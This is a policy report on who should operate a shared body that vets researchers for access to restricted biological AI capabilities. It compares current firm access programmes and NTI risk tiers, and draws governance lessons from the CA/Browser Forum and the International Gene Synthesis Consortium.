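# Who should operate a common vetting body for researchers seeking access to biological AI

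## What a common vetting body would do, and how firms vet biologists now

A common vetting body would check a researcher once, on behalf of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies, before they let her use biological capabilities that they withhold from the general public. AI companies have begun to reserve such capabilities for scientists and institutions they have vetted, and each company does its own vetting under its own rules. The candidates to run a common body are an industry consortium, an independent nonprofit, a government agency and an international organisation.

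If a virologist wants to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a single vaccine project, she or her institute now has to apply three times, and three sets of staff check much the same facts about who she is, where she works and what she wants. With a common vetting body, she would submit her documents once. The operator, the organisation that runs the body day to day and answers for its decisions, would then issue an approval, which is a decision that a named researcher or organisation may use a restricted biological capability. A company that acts on an approval issued by someone else is called a relying firm.

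### Why firms restrict biology at all

Much of biology is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can serve harm as readily as benefit. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity across Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into the antidote or the vaccine. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic gave dual use as its reason for measuring biological risk. Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) describes software that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers want those predictions, and so would someone trying to make the virus more dangerous.

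A model that refuses all such questions blocks vaccine developers as well as attackers. OpenAI says in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". To avoid this, Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. The public form, Fable, passes certain biology questions to a less capable model (Opus 4.8, when Fortune (2026) described the arrangement in June). The other form, Mythos, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to the tasks where Fable's safeguards are triggered. The difference is small, but a general science benchmark may not contain many of the questions the safeguards are meant to catch.

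How many biologists need vetting depends on how broadly a firm sets its filters. IntuitionLabs, a vendor whose figures deserve some caution, reports that an update in August 2026 cut Anthropic's biology-related rerouting by roughly 85 per cent. If so, that update removed much of the reason for an ordinary biologist to apply. The danger is also hard to measure, so any rule about how strictly to check people rests mostly on judgement. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND told The Irish Times that nobody can test the whole path to a weapon, because that would mean building one, and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists have not reached consensus on the level of risk.

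### The jobs, in order

A vetting body has six jobs, whoever runs it.

1. Prove identity. The checker establishes that the applicant is the person she claims to be. An automated test of an email address is the light version; a video call or a look at a government document is the heavier one.
2. Confirm affiliation. The checker establishes that she belongs to a real institution with some reason to do this work. Where the institution is the applicant, the checker also has to know that the person filling in the form may speak for it.
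3. Judge purpose. Does the project make scientific sense, and does it need the capability she is asking for?
4. Decide. The answer may be yes, no, or yes within limits, such as one model but not another.
5. Hear appeals. A refused applicant needs a hearing, preferably from someone other than the person who refused her.
6. Renew or withdraw. People change employers, projects end and passwords leak, so an approval that was sound in January may be wrong by June.

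The first three jobs make up the legitimacy check, which verifies that a person is who they say they are, belongs to a real institution and has a plausible scientific purpose. Identity and affiliation are mostly matters of record, so two competent checkers should agree about them. Judging purpose requires someone who can assess a research plan, and competent reviewers will sometimes disagree.

A standard-setter, which need not be the operator, must also decide what the checkers look for and how strict they are. Monitoring what approved people do with a model remains largely the AI firm's job, because the firm's servers receive their questions. An operator that wants to withdraw approvals for misuse will therefore depend on what firms tell it.

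### The NTI risk levels and the checks that go with them

The most detailed public scheme for matching checks to risk comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Carter and Butchello wrote it for NTI after six case-study interviews with developers and funders, 15 further interviews and a workshop in September 2025. It covers managed access to biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genomes or organisms. Managed access means releasing a tool only to users who meet stated conditions, which become stricter as the risk rises.

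They sort these tools into four levels and set two conditions for each level. The stricter condition applies when the user receives the full model, including its weights (the numerical values learned in training). The looser one applies when the developer keeps the model on its own computers and the user sends requests through an application programming interface (API).

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
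|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on varied protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
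| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Each phrase in the table adds checks to those before it. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automated email or phone check and show an affiliation through an institutional address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the checker doesn't know the institution, they look at its website or other public material. A user "with a reason" must also pass a phone or video call or show government identification, and must show a tie to the scientific community through publications, an ORCID record (a registry entry that identifies a researcher across their papers), a conference appearance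 or an employer with a relevant mission. The user must also complete a training course on preventing misuse, where one exists. For "a specific project", the checker also asks for documents, such as a grant or evidence that the institution supports or oversees the work, and may speak to a colleague who knows the plans.

API access is easier to manage because the developer keeps control. The developer can count a user's queries, notice odd patterns, screen requests for dangerous pathogens and cut off access. Once the weights are shared, a capable user can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and nobody can recall the model. Carter and Butchello add that an API widens access, since users need neither powerful computers nor much technical skill.

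A common vetting body would face two complications in using this scheme. First, NTI intended it for specialised tools, whereas the large AI firms' restricted features are mainly in language models. Because the firms host these models themselves, the body would most naturally use the API column, which requires a verified identity, a tie to science and a reason for access, but no project documents, even for a level 4 capability. Second, there is no best practice yet for assigning levels, and Carter and Butchello found that well-resourced developers' assessments were ad hoc and specific to their own tools. Two firms might put similar capabilities at levels 3 and 4, and the body's approval would then mean different things to each of them unless the standard-setter also graded the capabilities.

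The framework takes its checks from gene synthesis providers, which make DNA or RNA to order. When a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's, these providers often ask for more than level 4 requires.

### What the firms ask for now

A trusted access programme is one AI firm's scheme for giving vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. OpenAI has several, and organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology apply through a form called *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Applicants also answer questions about misconduct policies and reporting channels, controls against insider abuse, and the person named to oversee use of the models. NTI's checks include no equivalent of the insider controls. Much of this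 relies on attestation, in which the customer warrants that its answers are true and a false answer breaches the contract.

The terms are one-sided. A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and must cover third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms. OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion".

OpenAI has a separate vetting process for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported the launch in April 2026, with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. OpenAI wanted organisations that work on human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance. The preview was at first limited to enterprise customers in the United States, according to Knowledge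 Hub Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind* and i-SCOOP. About seven weeks later, in June, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, including some without an enterprise account, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the current rules. Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements may apply, and laboratories at US universities have a separate academic plan. There are two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for frontier biology. Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research, approval for the ChatGPT workspace does not cover the API, and one laboratory's approval does not cover a neighbouring department. Our virologist could therefore face repeated checks even if she used only OpenAI's models.

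OpenAI mostly vets institutions and leaves much of the vetting of individual scientists to their employers. An authorised member of the organisation applies, OpenAI reviews the application, and then a verified owner or administrator at the organisation accepts the terms and activates access. The organisation then chooses which of its staff get the model, although the newest Research model requires approval for the user as well as the organisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar idea about drug companies, whose staff already handle dangerous material under their own rules. "We can piggyback on those protocols", he said at a company event reported by The Irish Times. A common vetting body would have to decide early whether to approve people or institutions, because the firms currently lean towards institutions.

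Anthropic vets researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which was still invitation-only in early September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Researchers can now apply through it for the advanced capabilities of Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company developed its biology access programme in partnership with the US government. It is unclear how much say the government has over individual applicants, but it has had a say over whole models. Fortune reported in June that Washington was still restricting Fable 5 despite the limits Anthropic had added. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

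Google DeepMind has a trusted access programme that vets users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. Carter and Butchello describe an arrangement for AlphaFold 3, the company's protein structure model, that is close to their own two columns. Anyone may use a hosted version, and people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation may download the weights.

In the table, "not found" means we found no statement from the firm on that point, though the firm may well have published one.

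| Programme | Who may apply | What the firm asks for | Who decides | Questions and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, purpose, attested internal controls | OpenAI | OpenAI may suspend or end access; appeal route not found |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements; US university laboratories | Organisational verification, research and intended-use information | OpenAI reviews; the customer's owner or administrator gives final acceptance | Applicant follows the decision notice or contacts Support; independent appeal not found |
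| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers; Mythos goes to vetted organisations | Detailed criteria not found; 30-day data retention by default | Anthropic; government role in single cases not found | Not found |
| Google DeepMind, trusted access programme | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The final column contains the least. A scientist whom OpenAI turns down for GPT-Rosalind can ask about the decision, but OpenAI warns that a new submission does not guarantee approval. No outsider reviews the refusal. A mistaken refusal by a common vetting body would do more harm, since it could shut a scientist out of every firm that relies on the body.

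### Whether a joint scheme exists

There is no known joint scheme for vetting researchers as of October 2026, though one may exist. On their application pages, OpenAI and Anthropic each describe only their own checks. Neither firm mentions mutual recognition there, in which firms accept one another's approvals without repeating the check.

The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* carries the announcement of a British AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies promise the lab trusted access to their models, and Google DeepMind "will look to" do the same. The lab's announced work is detecting biological threats and developing vaccines and treatments, and its stated mission does not include deciding who else gets access. NTI's plans are closer to a common vetting body.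 Jaime Yassif wrote on NTI's site, a month after the framework appeared, that NTI would define risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. A demonstration platform for biological tools is still some way from a body whose approvals rival AI firms would honour.

### Criteria for judging an operator

Seven criteria matter in choosing an operator. *Authority* is the power to enforce a decision. OpenAI has it by contract and a government has it by law, whereas a new body would have only what firms or legislators gave it. *Information* is what the operator can find out about an applicant and her later conduct. Institutions know their staff, AI firms see the queries, and governments may know of an investigation that the other two don't.

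*Independence* means that the body is free from the parties with a stake in its decisions. The danger is capture, in which the interests that a body is meant to restrain or serve impartially gain control of its rules or decisions. Independence conflicts with the need for information, because the firms and governments that know most about applicants also have commercial or political reasons to favour some of them.

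*Speed* matters because a slow check holds up legitimate work, including work on an outbreak. Many scientists could apply, since Anthropic alone offered them 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Most recipients may never need restricted biology, but even a small fraction would keep reviewers busy. More checks also raise the *cost*, and the smaller organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed already worried about legal fees and the staff time needed to verify each user.

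*Acceptance by firms* determines whether a common vetting body saves researchers any work. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all repeat the body's check, a virologist seeking access from all three will have to complete four applications instead of three.

The present programmes look weakest on *fairness across countries*. The GPT-Rosalind launch was limited to the United States, and an academic plan still is. Open eligibility would not fix this by itself. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual marks of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to weigh the evidence. Human review would help good scientists at obscure institutes, but it would make the process slower and more expensive.

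## How to divide the powers, as web browsers and certificate authorities do

Operating a common vetting body involves at least five powers: writing the standard, gathering evidence about a researcher, deciding on her application, auditing the people who decide, and refusing to act on an approval. In its own programmes, OpenAI writes the criteria, reads the applications, makes the decisions and can end access at its discretion. Moving all of these powers to an outsider would be the simplest way to build a common body, but rival firms would probably object, since each would have to open its most sensitive features to people it had no say in approving.

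The web already uses a more divided arrangement. Browser makers mostly leave it to other organisations, called certificate authorities, to check that a site claiming to be a bank really belongs to the bank. The browser makers help write the rules for the check and can stop relying on an authority that does it badly. Many of the parties compete with one another, and they argue and vote in public, so there is a good record of who prevails when they disagree.

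### How a browser comes to trust a website

Suppose a hospital sets up a website and asks a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites, for a certificate. The authority checks that the hospital controls the domain name, for instance by asking it to place a particular code on the site. It then issues the certificate, a small signed file that ties the domain name to a cryptographic key. When a patient visits the site, her browser receives the certificate and follows the signatures back to the authority's "root" certificate. If that root is on the browser's list of trusted roots, the page opens; otherwise, she sees a full-screen warning.

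Browser makers get their power from that list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each have a root program, a team that chooses the authorities on the list by its own rules. The programs don't have to agree with one another.

Certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers write a common set of rules, the Baseline Requirements, through a group called the CA/Browser Forum, so that authorities don't have to satisfy several unrelated rulebooks. Under its *Bylaws*, the Forum has no corporate status, bank account or regulatory power, and members fund its website and mailing lists through voluntary contributions. The Baseline Requirements are binding because authorities must follow them to stay on browser makers' lists of trusted authorities.

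A root program may also add its own rules. Sleevi (2020), in *Ballot SC31*, explained from Google's perspective that this causes trouble because outside auditors do not normally check the extra rules, and an authority that applies to several programs struggles to work out which requirements it must meet. If AI firms accepted a common standard and then each added a few conditions, researchers would face the same confusion.

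Outside auditors supply much of the evidence that an authority follows the common rules. The CA/Browser Forum's *Server Certificate Working Group Charter*, which governs the group that writes the web rules, gives an authority a vote only if it has a public audit report from a qualified auditor under a recognised scheme. The report must cover at least 60 days of actual operation, ending no more than 15 months ago. Government authorities may use a different scheme if it is comparable and open to public review. The auditor examines whether the authority's controls worked and does not decide whether the hospital gets its certificate.

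### Who votes on the common rules

The Forum's voting members are either "certificate issuers", which are the authorities, or "certificate consumers", which are the browser makers and other firms whose software relies on certificates. Each organisation has one vote, whatever its size. Any voting member may propose a change if two others endorse it. Discussion lasts at least seven days, followed by seven days of voting on a public mailing list.

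To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes that issuers cast and 50 per cent plus one of the votes that consumers cast, with at least one yes in each class. Abstentions do not count towards these thresholds, but they do count towards the quorum, which is more than half the average number of voting members at the previous three meetings. Either class can therefore block a proposal, however many members the other has.

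Under the charter, a certificate authority loses its vote if no browser maker in the group accepts its current certificates, so the browser makers together determine which authorities can vote. Website owners and ordinary users have no vote, although anyone may sign up as an "interested party" and take part in some discussions.

### Apple imposes the rule that the Forum rejected

In 2019 a certificate could last for up to 825 days. Google's Ryan Sleevi proposed cutting this to about a year, and Apple and the nonprofit authority Let's Encrypt endorsed the proposal. An authority could reuse old evidence for 825 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825, so a misreading of the rules might continue to affect certificates for four and a half years. All seven certificate consumers voted yes. The issuers voted 11 in favour and 20 against, with two abstentions, according to the CA/Browser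 Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). The proposal needed 21 of the 31 issuer votes that counted, so it failed. An earlier attempt had failed in February 2017, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22*.

The authorities had reasons beyond their own convenience. Entrust voted against the ballot because, as Bailey (2019) explained in *Ballot SC22*, nobody had produced a comprehensive security analysis and the customers who answered surveys disliked the idea. DigiCert, another authority, found that 81 per cent of its responding customers opposed the ballot and that 70 per cent had no automation for replacing certificates.

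Apple went ahead regardless, telling a Forum meeting in February 2020 that its software would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days. Entrust had voted no, but it promised in *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) to cap all its public certificates at that length. In May, Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, asked Apple on the Forum's mailing list whether a longer certificate would breach its root policy, since only Apple could answer. TechRadar's *Apple may have just changed a key part of how the internet works* reported that Google and Mozilla were set to follow soon.

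In July 2020 the Forum added the 398-day limit to the Baseline Requirements as part of a wider ballot to align them with the browsers' rules. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) records 15 issuers in favour and 4 against, with no consumer opposed. Seven of the authorities that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes. Cisco supported shorter lifetimes but abstained. Its reason, given by Purvis (2020) in *VOTING BEGINS*, was that the Forum might damage its ability to reach consensus in future by adopting elements it had previously rejected.

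The security case had hardly changed in ten months. But certificate authorities could no longer sell two-year certificates that would work in Safari, so they had little left to protect by voting no. They could veto changes to the common standard, but they couldn't control which certificates Apple would accept.

### The 47-day ballot

By 2025 the authorities had stopped voting against shorter lifetimes. Apple's Clint Wilson proposed gradually reducing them to 47 days, and Google Chrome, Mozilla and the authority Sectigo endorsed the proposal. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed in April. Twenty-five issuers voted for it, none voted against and five abstained, while all four consumers voted for it. Zacharopoulos (2025) announced in *Results of Review Period* that it took effect on 16 May.

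The maximum certificate lifetime falls in steps to 200, 100 and finally 47 days, according to Feisty Duck's *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days*. The 200-day limit has been in force since March 2026, the 100-day limit begins on 15 March 2027, and the 47-day limit begins on 15 March 2029. The certificate authority SSL.com has issued 198-day certificates, just under the current limit, since 11 March 2026, according to its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

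Two of the proposers' arguments apply to researchers as well. A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that something has changed. Cancelling a bad certificate early is also unreliable, because browsers have to check its status and the result may arrive late or not at all. The ballot also limits how long an authority may reuse old evidence, and the limit depends on the type of evidence. Proof of control over a domain will eventually last 10 days, down from 398, while other evidence, such as an organisation's identity, may last 398 days, down from 825. A vetting standard could similarly set a longer limit for passport checks, which go out of date slowly, than for proof of employment, since a researcher may leave her job at any time.

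It is hard to tell how willingly the 25 authorities voted yes. The gradual timetable gave customers years to automate, which met part of the 2019 objection, and the proposers left room to change the plan if problems appeared. But every authority also knew what had happened after the last refusal. A month after the vote, Wang (2025), in *Server Cert WG name*, wrote that only browsers could say yes or no and "the CA only can say OOOOOK", and suggested renaming the group the Browser/CA Forum.

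### Chrome stops trusting Entrust

Apple's 398-day rule applied to every authority, but in June 2024 Google used its root program against a single one, Entrust. Chrome's policy is to keep an authority on its list only if the authority's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it there, and Google decided that Entrust no longer met that standard. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. It announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates by default, from a date that Google later set at 12 November 2024.

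Google tried to limit disruption to websites and their users. Certificates that Entrust had issued before the deadline kept working, and companies could override the block on their own networks. Website owners had time to buy from one of the many other authorities on Chrome's list. Chrome on iPhones was unaffected, because Apple's policies prevent Google from using its own list there.

In a post to a public mailing list, *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome team's Ryan Dickson (2024) linked to public incident reports and accused Entrust of wilfully breaching the Baseline Requirements, reporting late and incompletely, and failing to understand what caused the incidents. Entrust had already submitted a report on its failings and, given another chance, a second one, which Dickson found only superficially better. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust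 Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, telling customers that the events had "no security implications".

Both men could be right. Google based its case on a record of unreliable conduct and did not need to show that an attacker had exploited an Entrust certificate. AI firms would want the same freedom to drop a careless vetting organisation, because nobody should have to wait for a biological attack before doing so.

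The case also shows that the web does not fully separate these powers. Google had a vote on the common rules, judged whether Entrust had broken them and imposed the penalty. It said it might trust Entrust again one day, but named no outside body that could hear an appeal. The main restraint on Google was that anyone could read the incident reports and judge whether they supported the charges. Entrust still kept its place in the Forum for a time, and was one of the five authorities that abstained on the 47-day ballot.

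### The same roles in researcher vetting

In researcher vetting, the scientist corresponds to the website, the operator to the certificate authority, and the firm that relies on the vetting to the browser maker.

| Power | On the web | In researcher vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Write the common standard | Authorities and browser makers, voting in the Forum | A standard-setter in which operators and AI firms both vote |
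| Gather evidence | Certificate authority | Operator, with help from the researcher's institution |
| Decide on the applicant | Certificate authority | Operator |
| Audit the decision-maker | Outside auditors under a recognised scheme | Outside auditors with access to confidential files |
| Refuse an approval | Each browser maker's root program | Each relying firm |

In biology, someone must also decide how dangerous each capability is, a task that the table leaves out. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, would leave this to the AI firms, which would work with specialists to sort their models' outputs into risk categories and name the credential that each category requires. In his illustration, basic knowledge is open to all, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate.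 Outsiders would issue the credentials, and the firm would look them up when a user asked a question. This division is sensible because firms know their own models, while the outsiders know the people seeking access. The firms would still have to agree on common categories.

Suppose a standard-setter used the Forum's thresholds, with six vetting organisations in one class and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the other. Someone proposes that approvals for the most dangerous capabilities should lapse after six months instead of twelve. All three firms vote yes. Three vetting organisations vote yes, two vote no because renewals take staff time, and one abstains. Abstentions don't count, so the proposal has three of five votes in that class, or 60 per cent, and fails. If one of the two opponents abstained instead, it would have three of four, or 75 per cent, and pass.

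A standard-setter with only a few relying firms would have to choose the wording of their voting threshold deliberately. The Forum's bylaws require "fifty percent (50%) plus one (1)" of the consumer votes, while the working group's charter requires more than 50 per cent. With three firms voting, half plus one is two and a half votes, so on a literal reading of the bylaws all three must agree and each has a veto. Under the charter's wording, two are enough.

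If the proposal fails, Anthropic can still announce that it will ignore any approval more than six months old, just as Apple announced that it would ignore certificates with long lifetimes. Researchers who want Anthropic's models will then ask for renewal every six months. The vetting organisations will provide it, and the twelve-month rule will soon have no practical effect. The two-class vote gives vetting organisations a say in the common minimum, but it cannot stop a large firm from demanding more.

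These examples involve several vetting organisations, but most people probably imagine a common vetting body as a single organisation. A sole operator would be the only member of the issuer class, so its vote could block every change to the rules that bind it. The standard-setter would have to add other members to that class, perhaps research institutions and biosecurity specialists, or deny the operator a vote. Firms would also find it harder to refuse the operator's approvals. Google could drop Entrust because website owners could get certificates elsewhere. A firm that dropped the only operator would have to vet everyone itself again, so it would probably tolerate a good deal of poor work first. Two accredited operators would make the threat of being dropped credible, though they would duplicate some staff.

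### Where the comparison fails

Bad certificates leave a public record. Since April 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to carry proof that they were entered in public logs, according to Feisty Duck's *One year certificate lifetimes are coming*. Sleevi's *GoDaddy* reports that the certificate authority GoDaddy issued certificates that exceeded the 398-day limit on lifetimes after it took effect, and links to an example. Anyone could confirm the breach by comparing the certificate's start and expiry dates.

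Nothing comparable exposes a wrongly approved researcher. Her passport, job and publications may all be genuine. A public register of everyone with access to dangerous capabilities would show thieves whose accounts to steal, and any project descriptions in it would reveal unpublished research. Even with a register, outsiders could not see what she intended. Harm might follow years later or never, so an operator with a clean record may just have been lucky.

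Audits therefore matter more here than on the web, where the public can also detect failures. An auditor who reads a sample of files can catch a skipped identity check or an approval that stayed active after the job it depended on had ended. Covert test applications can show whether the operator accepts a false identity. Neither method will catch a real scientist who has a sound project but intends harm. The only remaining safeguard against her is the AI firm's monitoring of how she uses the model.

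A machine can test who controls a domain, but the operator of a vetting body also has to judge a researcher's purpose. A firm that accused the operator of poor judgement would therefore have a much harder case to prove than Google had against Entrust.

AI firms that host their own models have an advantage over browser makers because they can shut out a user as soon as they learn of a problem. Unreliable cancellation therefore matters much less for them. Annual renewal combined with prompt notice of job changes might protect about as well as a very short renewal cycle, and it would take less of researchers' time.

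The most worrying difference is that AI firms may have a commercial reason to want laxer vetting, whereas browser makers used their power in all three web disputes to make authorities stricter. An AI firm earns money from the customers an operator approves, so it might use the same power to demand quicker and looser checks, or to favour whichever operator approves applicants most often. One possible remedy is to copy the Forum's charter, under which a browser maker that stops requiring the Baseline Requirements loses its vote. A firm that accepted approvals below the common minimum could lose its vote in the same way, though this may not deter a firm that would gain a large market.

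### Letting research institutions vouch for their staff

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a different division of powers, with no central operator. A researcher applies through her university, company or hospital, which confirms her identity and role, judges the proposed use and vouches for her. The host, which is the firm that runs the model, keeps its own list of institutions it trusts to vouch for researchers.

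Each host also sets its own criteria for the list, with stricter criteria for more dangerous tools. It might look for a biosafety committee, a record of compliance, or federally funded research already subject to oversight rules. The host of a small protein model would require little, while the host of a model that can design whole genomes might accept only institutions with demonstrated oversight. Visiting scholars and independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them and answer for their conduct. Hosts would also refuse anyone on US government sanctions, terrorism or export-control lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

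The proposal borrows from banks, which must identify their customers and then watch for suspicious transactions. Once a researcher has access, the host would screen the sequences the model produces for her and check for patterns that don't fit her stated purpose. Sequences resembling influenza proteins would trigger a review, which someone developing an influenza vaccine would pass, but a user who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would be investigated more closely. Staff, rather than software, would decide whether to suspend anyone.

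The penalties would fall on institutions as well as individuals. A university that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share an exclusion list so that a user banned by one firm could not move to a competitor. Feldman and her co-authors cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, as their main precedent for this delegation. Federal law defines the controlled agents and bars certain people, the Justice Department assesses security risks, and each laboratory controls day-to-day access.

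In web terms, the plan makes every university a certificate authority and has every AI firm keep its own root program, but with no equivalent of the CA/Browser Forum and no required outside audit. Its advantages are that an employer knows far more about a scientist than a distant reviewer does, and that firms could start immediately through their terms of service. OpenAI already does something similar when it approves an organisation and lets the organisation choose its users.

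A university also has a conflict of interest. It shares in the grants and prestige that its scientists bring, and it would be vouching for its own people, whereas a certificate authority mostly vouches for its customers. The threat of losing access for everyone gives a university reason to check carefully beforehand, but also to keep quiet if something goes wrong. Feldman and colleagues accept that a hostile state could set up a front institution, that a malicious insider with a genuine post is hard to detect, and that the scheme cannot control open models, which anyone can run without a host.

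Their plan would not end duplication either. The scientist would deal with her own institution, but the institution would have to satisfy three firms, each with its own criteria. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the US standards agency NIST could bring the parties together to write voluntary standards, which would supply the missing standard-setter. They also envisage the government vetting individuals directly for the riskiest models.

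A common vetting body could fill the remaining gaps by checking institutions instead of individual scientists. It would keep one list of trusted institutions for all the firms that rely on it, audit how those institutions vouch for their staff, and vet researchers without an institution to sponsor them. It should also hear appeals, which the proposal leaves to each host, and have the authority to remove names from the shared exclusion list.

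## An industry consortium as operator

In the 2000s, companies that make DNA to order faced much the same problem as AI companies do now. A few of their customers might turn the product into a weapon, there were few rules on how to check customers, and each firm did what it thought best. Several rivals eventually formed a trade association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to follow one screening protocol. The largest AI developers also have a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum. If they wanted to run a common vetting body themselves, the Forum would be the obvious organization to host it, and the IGSC's record is the best guide to how well that might work.

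### How rival DNA companies came to share a protocol

The IGSC was the industry's third attempt at cooperation. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first to 2006, when seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their biosecurity practices and lobby for well-designed regulation before anything bad happened. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Meanwhile, five German firms outside the consortium started their own association and drafted a code of conduct under which experts would examine orders that resembled a known pathogen, although the experts' time was expensive and the price of DNA was falling.

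In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper method in which software would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and no human would analyse the results. *Nature* wrote of a "standards war". Critics objected that many firms already screened more effectively, and by September the two companies had dropped the idea. In November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required expert review and closely resembled the German code. In later testimony to a US commission, the IGSC described its members as "competitors when in pursuit of our commercial missions" who had come together to protect public safety.

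A vetting consortium that relied on volunteers would probably fade, as the first DNA consortium did, because checking applicants is daily work. Large AI firms may also press for a cheap standard, although criticism was enough to defeat one in 2009.

### What members must check

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) calls itself a trade organisation and has been a not-for-profit California corporation since 2015. James Diggans, who chairs its board, is also vice president for policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a member company. To join, a provider must show that it can screen orders. Members commit to following the IGSC's protocol but need not pass any further test, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium that counted 23 IGSC members.

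The Harmonized Screening Protocol has five parts: sequence screening, customer screening, record-keeping, order refusal and reporting, and legal compliance. Under the original version, as described by Epstein and colleagues, a customer gave an institution's name, a shipping address, a country, a phone number and an email address, and the provider checked the customer's name against national databases. A customer who wanted sequences from a controlled pathogen also had to state the intended use and pass a separate verification. Since 2017, consortium members have promised to supply such sequences only to genuine laboratories in government, universities, nonprofit institutes or industry that can show they do legitimate research.

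Version 3.0, which the consortium released in September 2024, adds advice on judging customers. A customer should come across as knowledgeable and consistent, and the provider should have enough expertise to follow the details of her research. Members may sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers only if the resellers identify the end users and show that they comply. An earlier consortium announcement in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* ruled out resellers altogether.

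Consortium members must keep every sequence-screening result for at least eight years. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended the same period in its 2010 guidance, because prosecutors have eight years to bring a charge of possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose. In 2023, HHS recommended three years, or eight if possible. An operator that vets AI users would need a similar reason for the period it chose, since its files would hold passports and unpublished research plans.

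### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

Writers often credit the IGSC with 80 per cent of the market. The figure comes from the founding press release of November 2009, in which the five founders claimed 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis *capacity* (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). The next day, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) gave them 80 per cent of the synthetic DNA market. The trade publication GEN wrote that they produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. The consortium later repeated the figure for its enlarged membership, and a report by the think tank IFP, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, gives it as a share of the industry.

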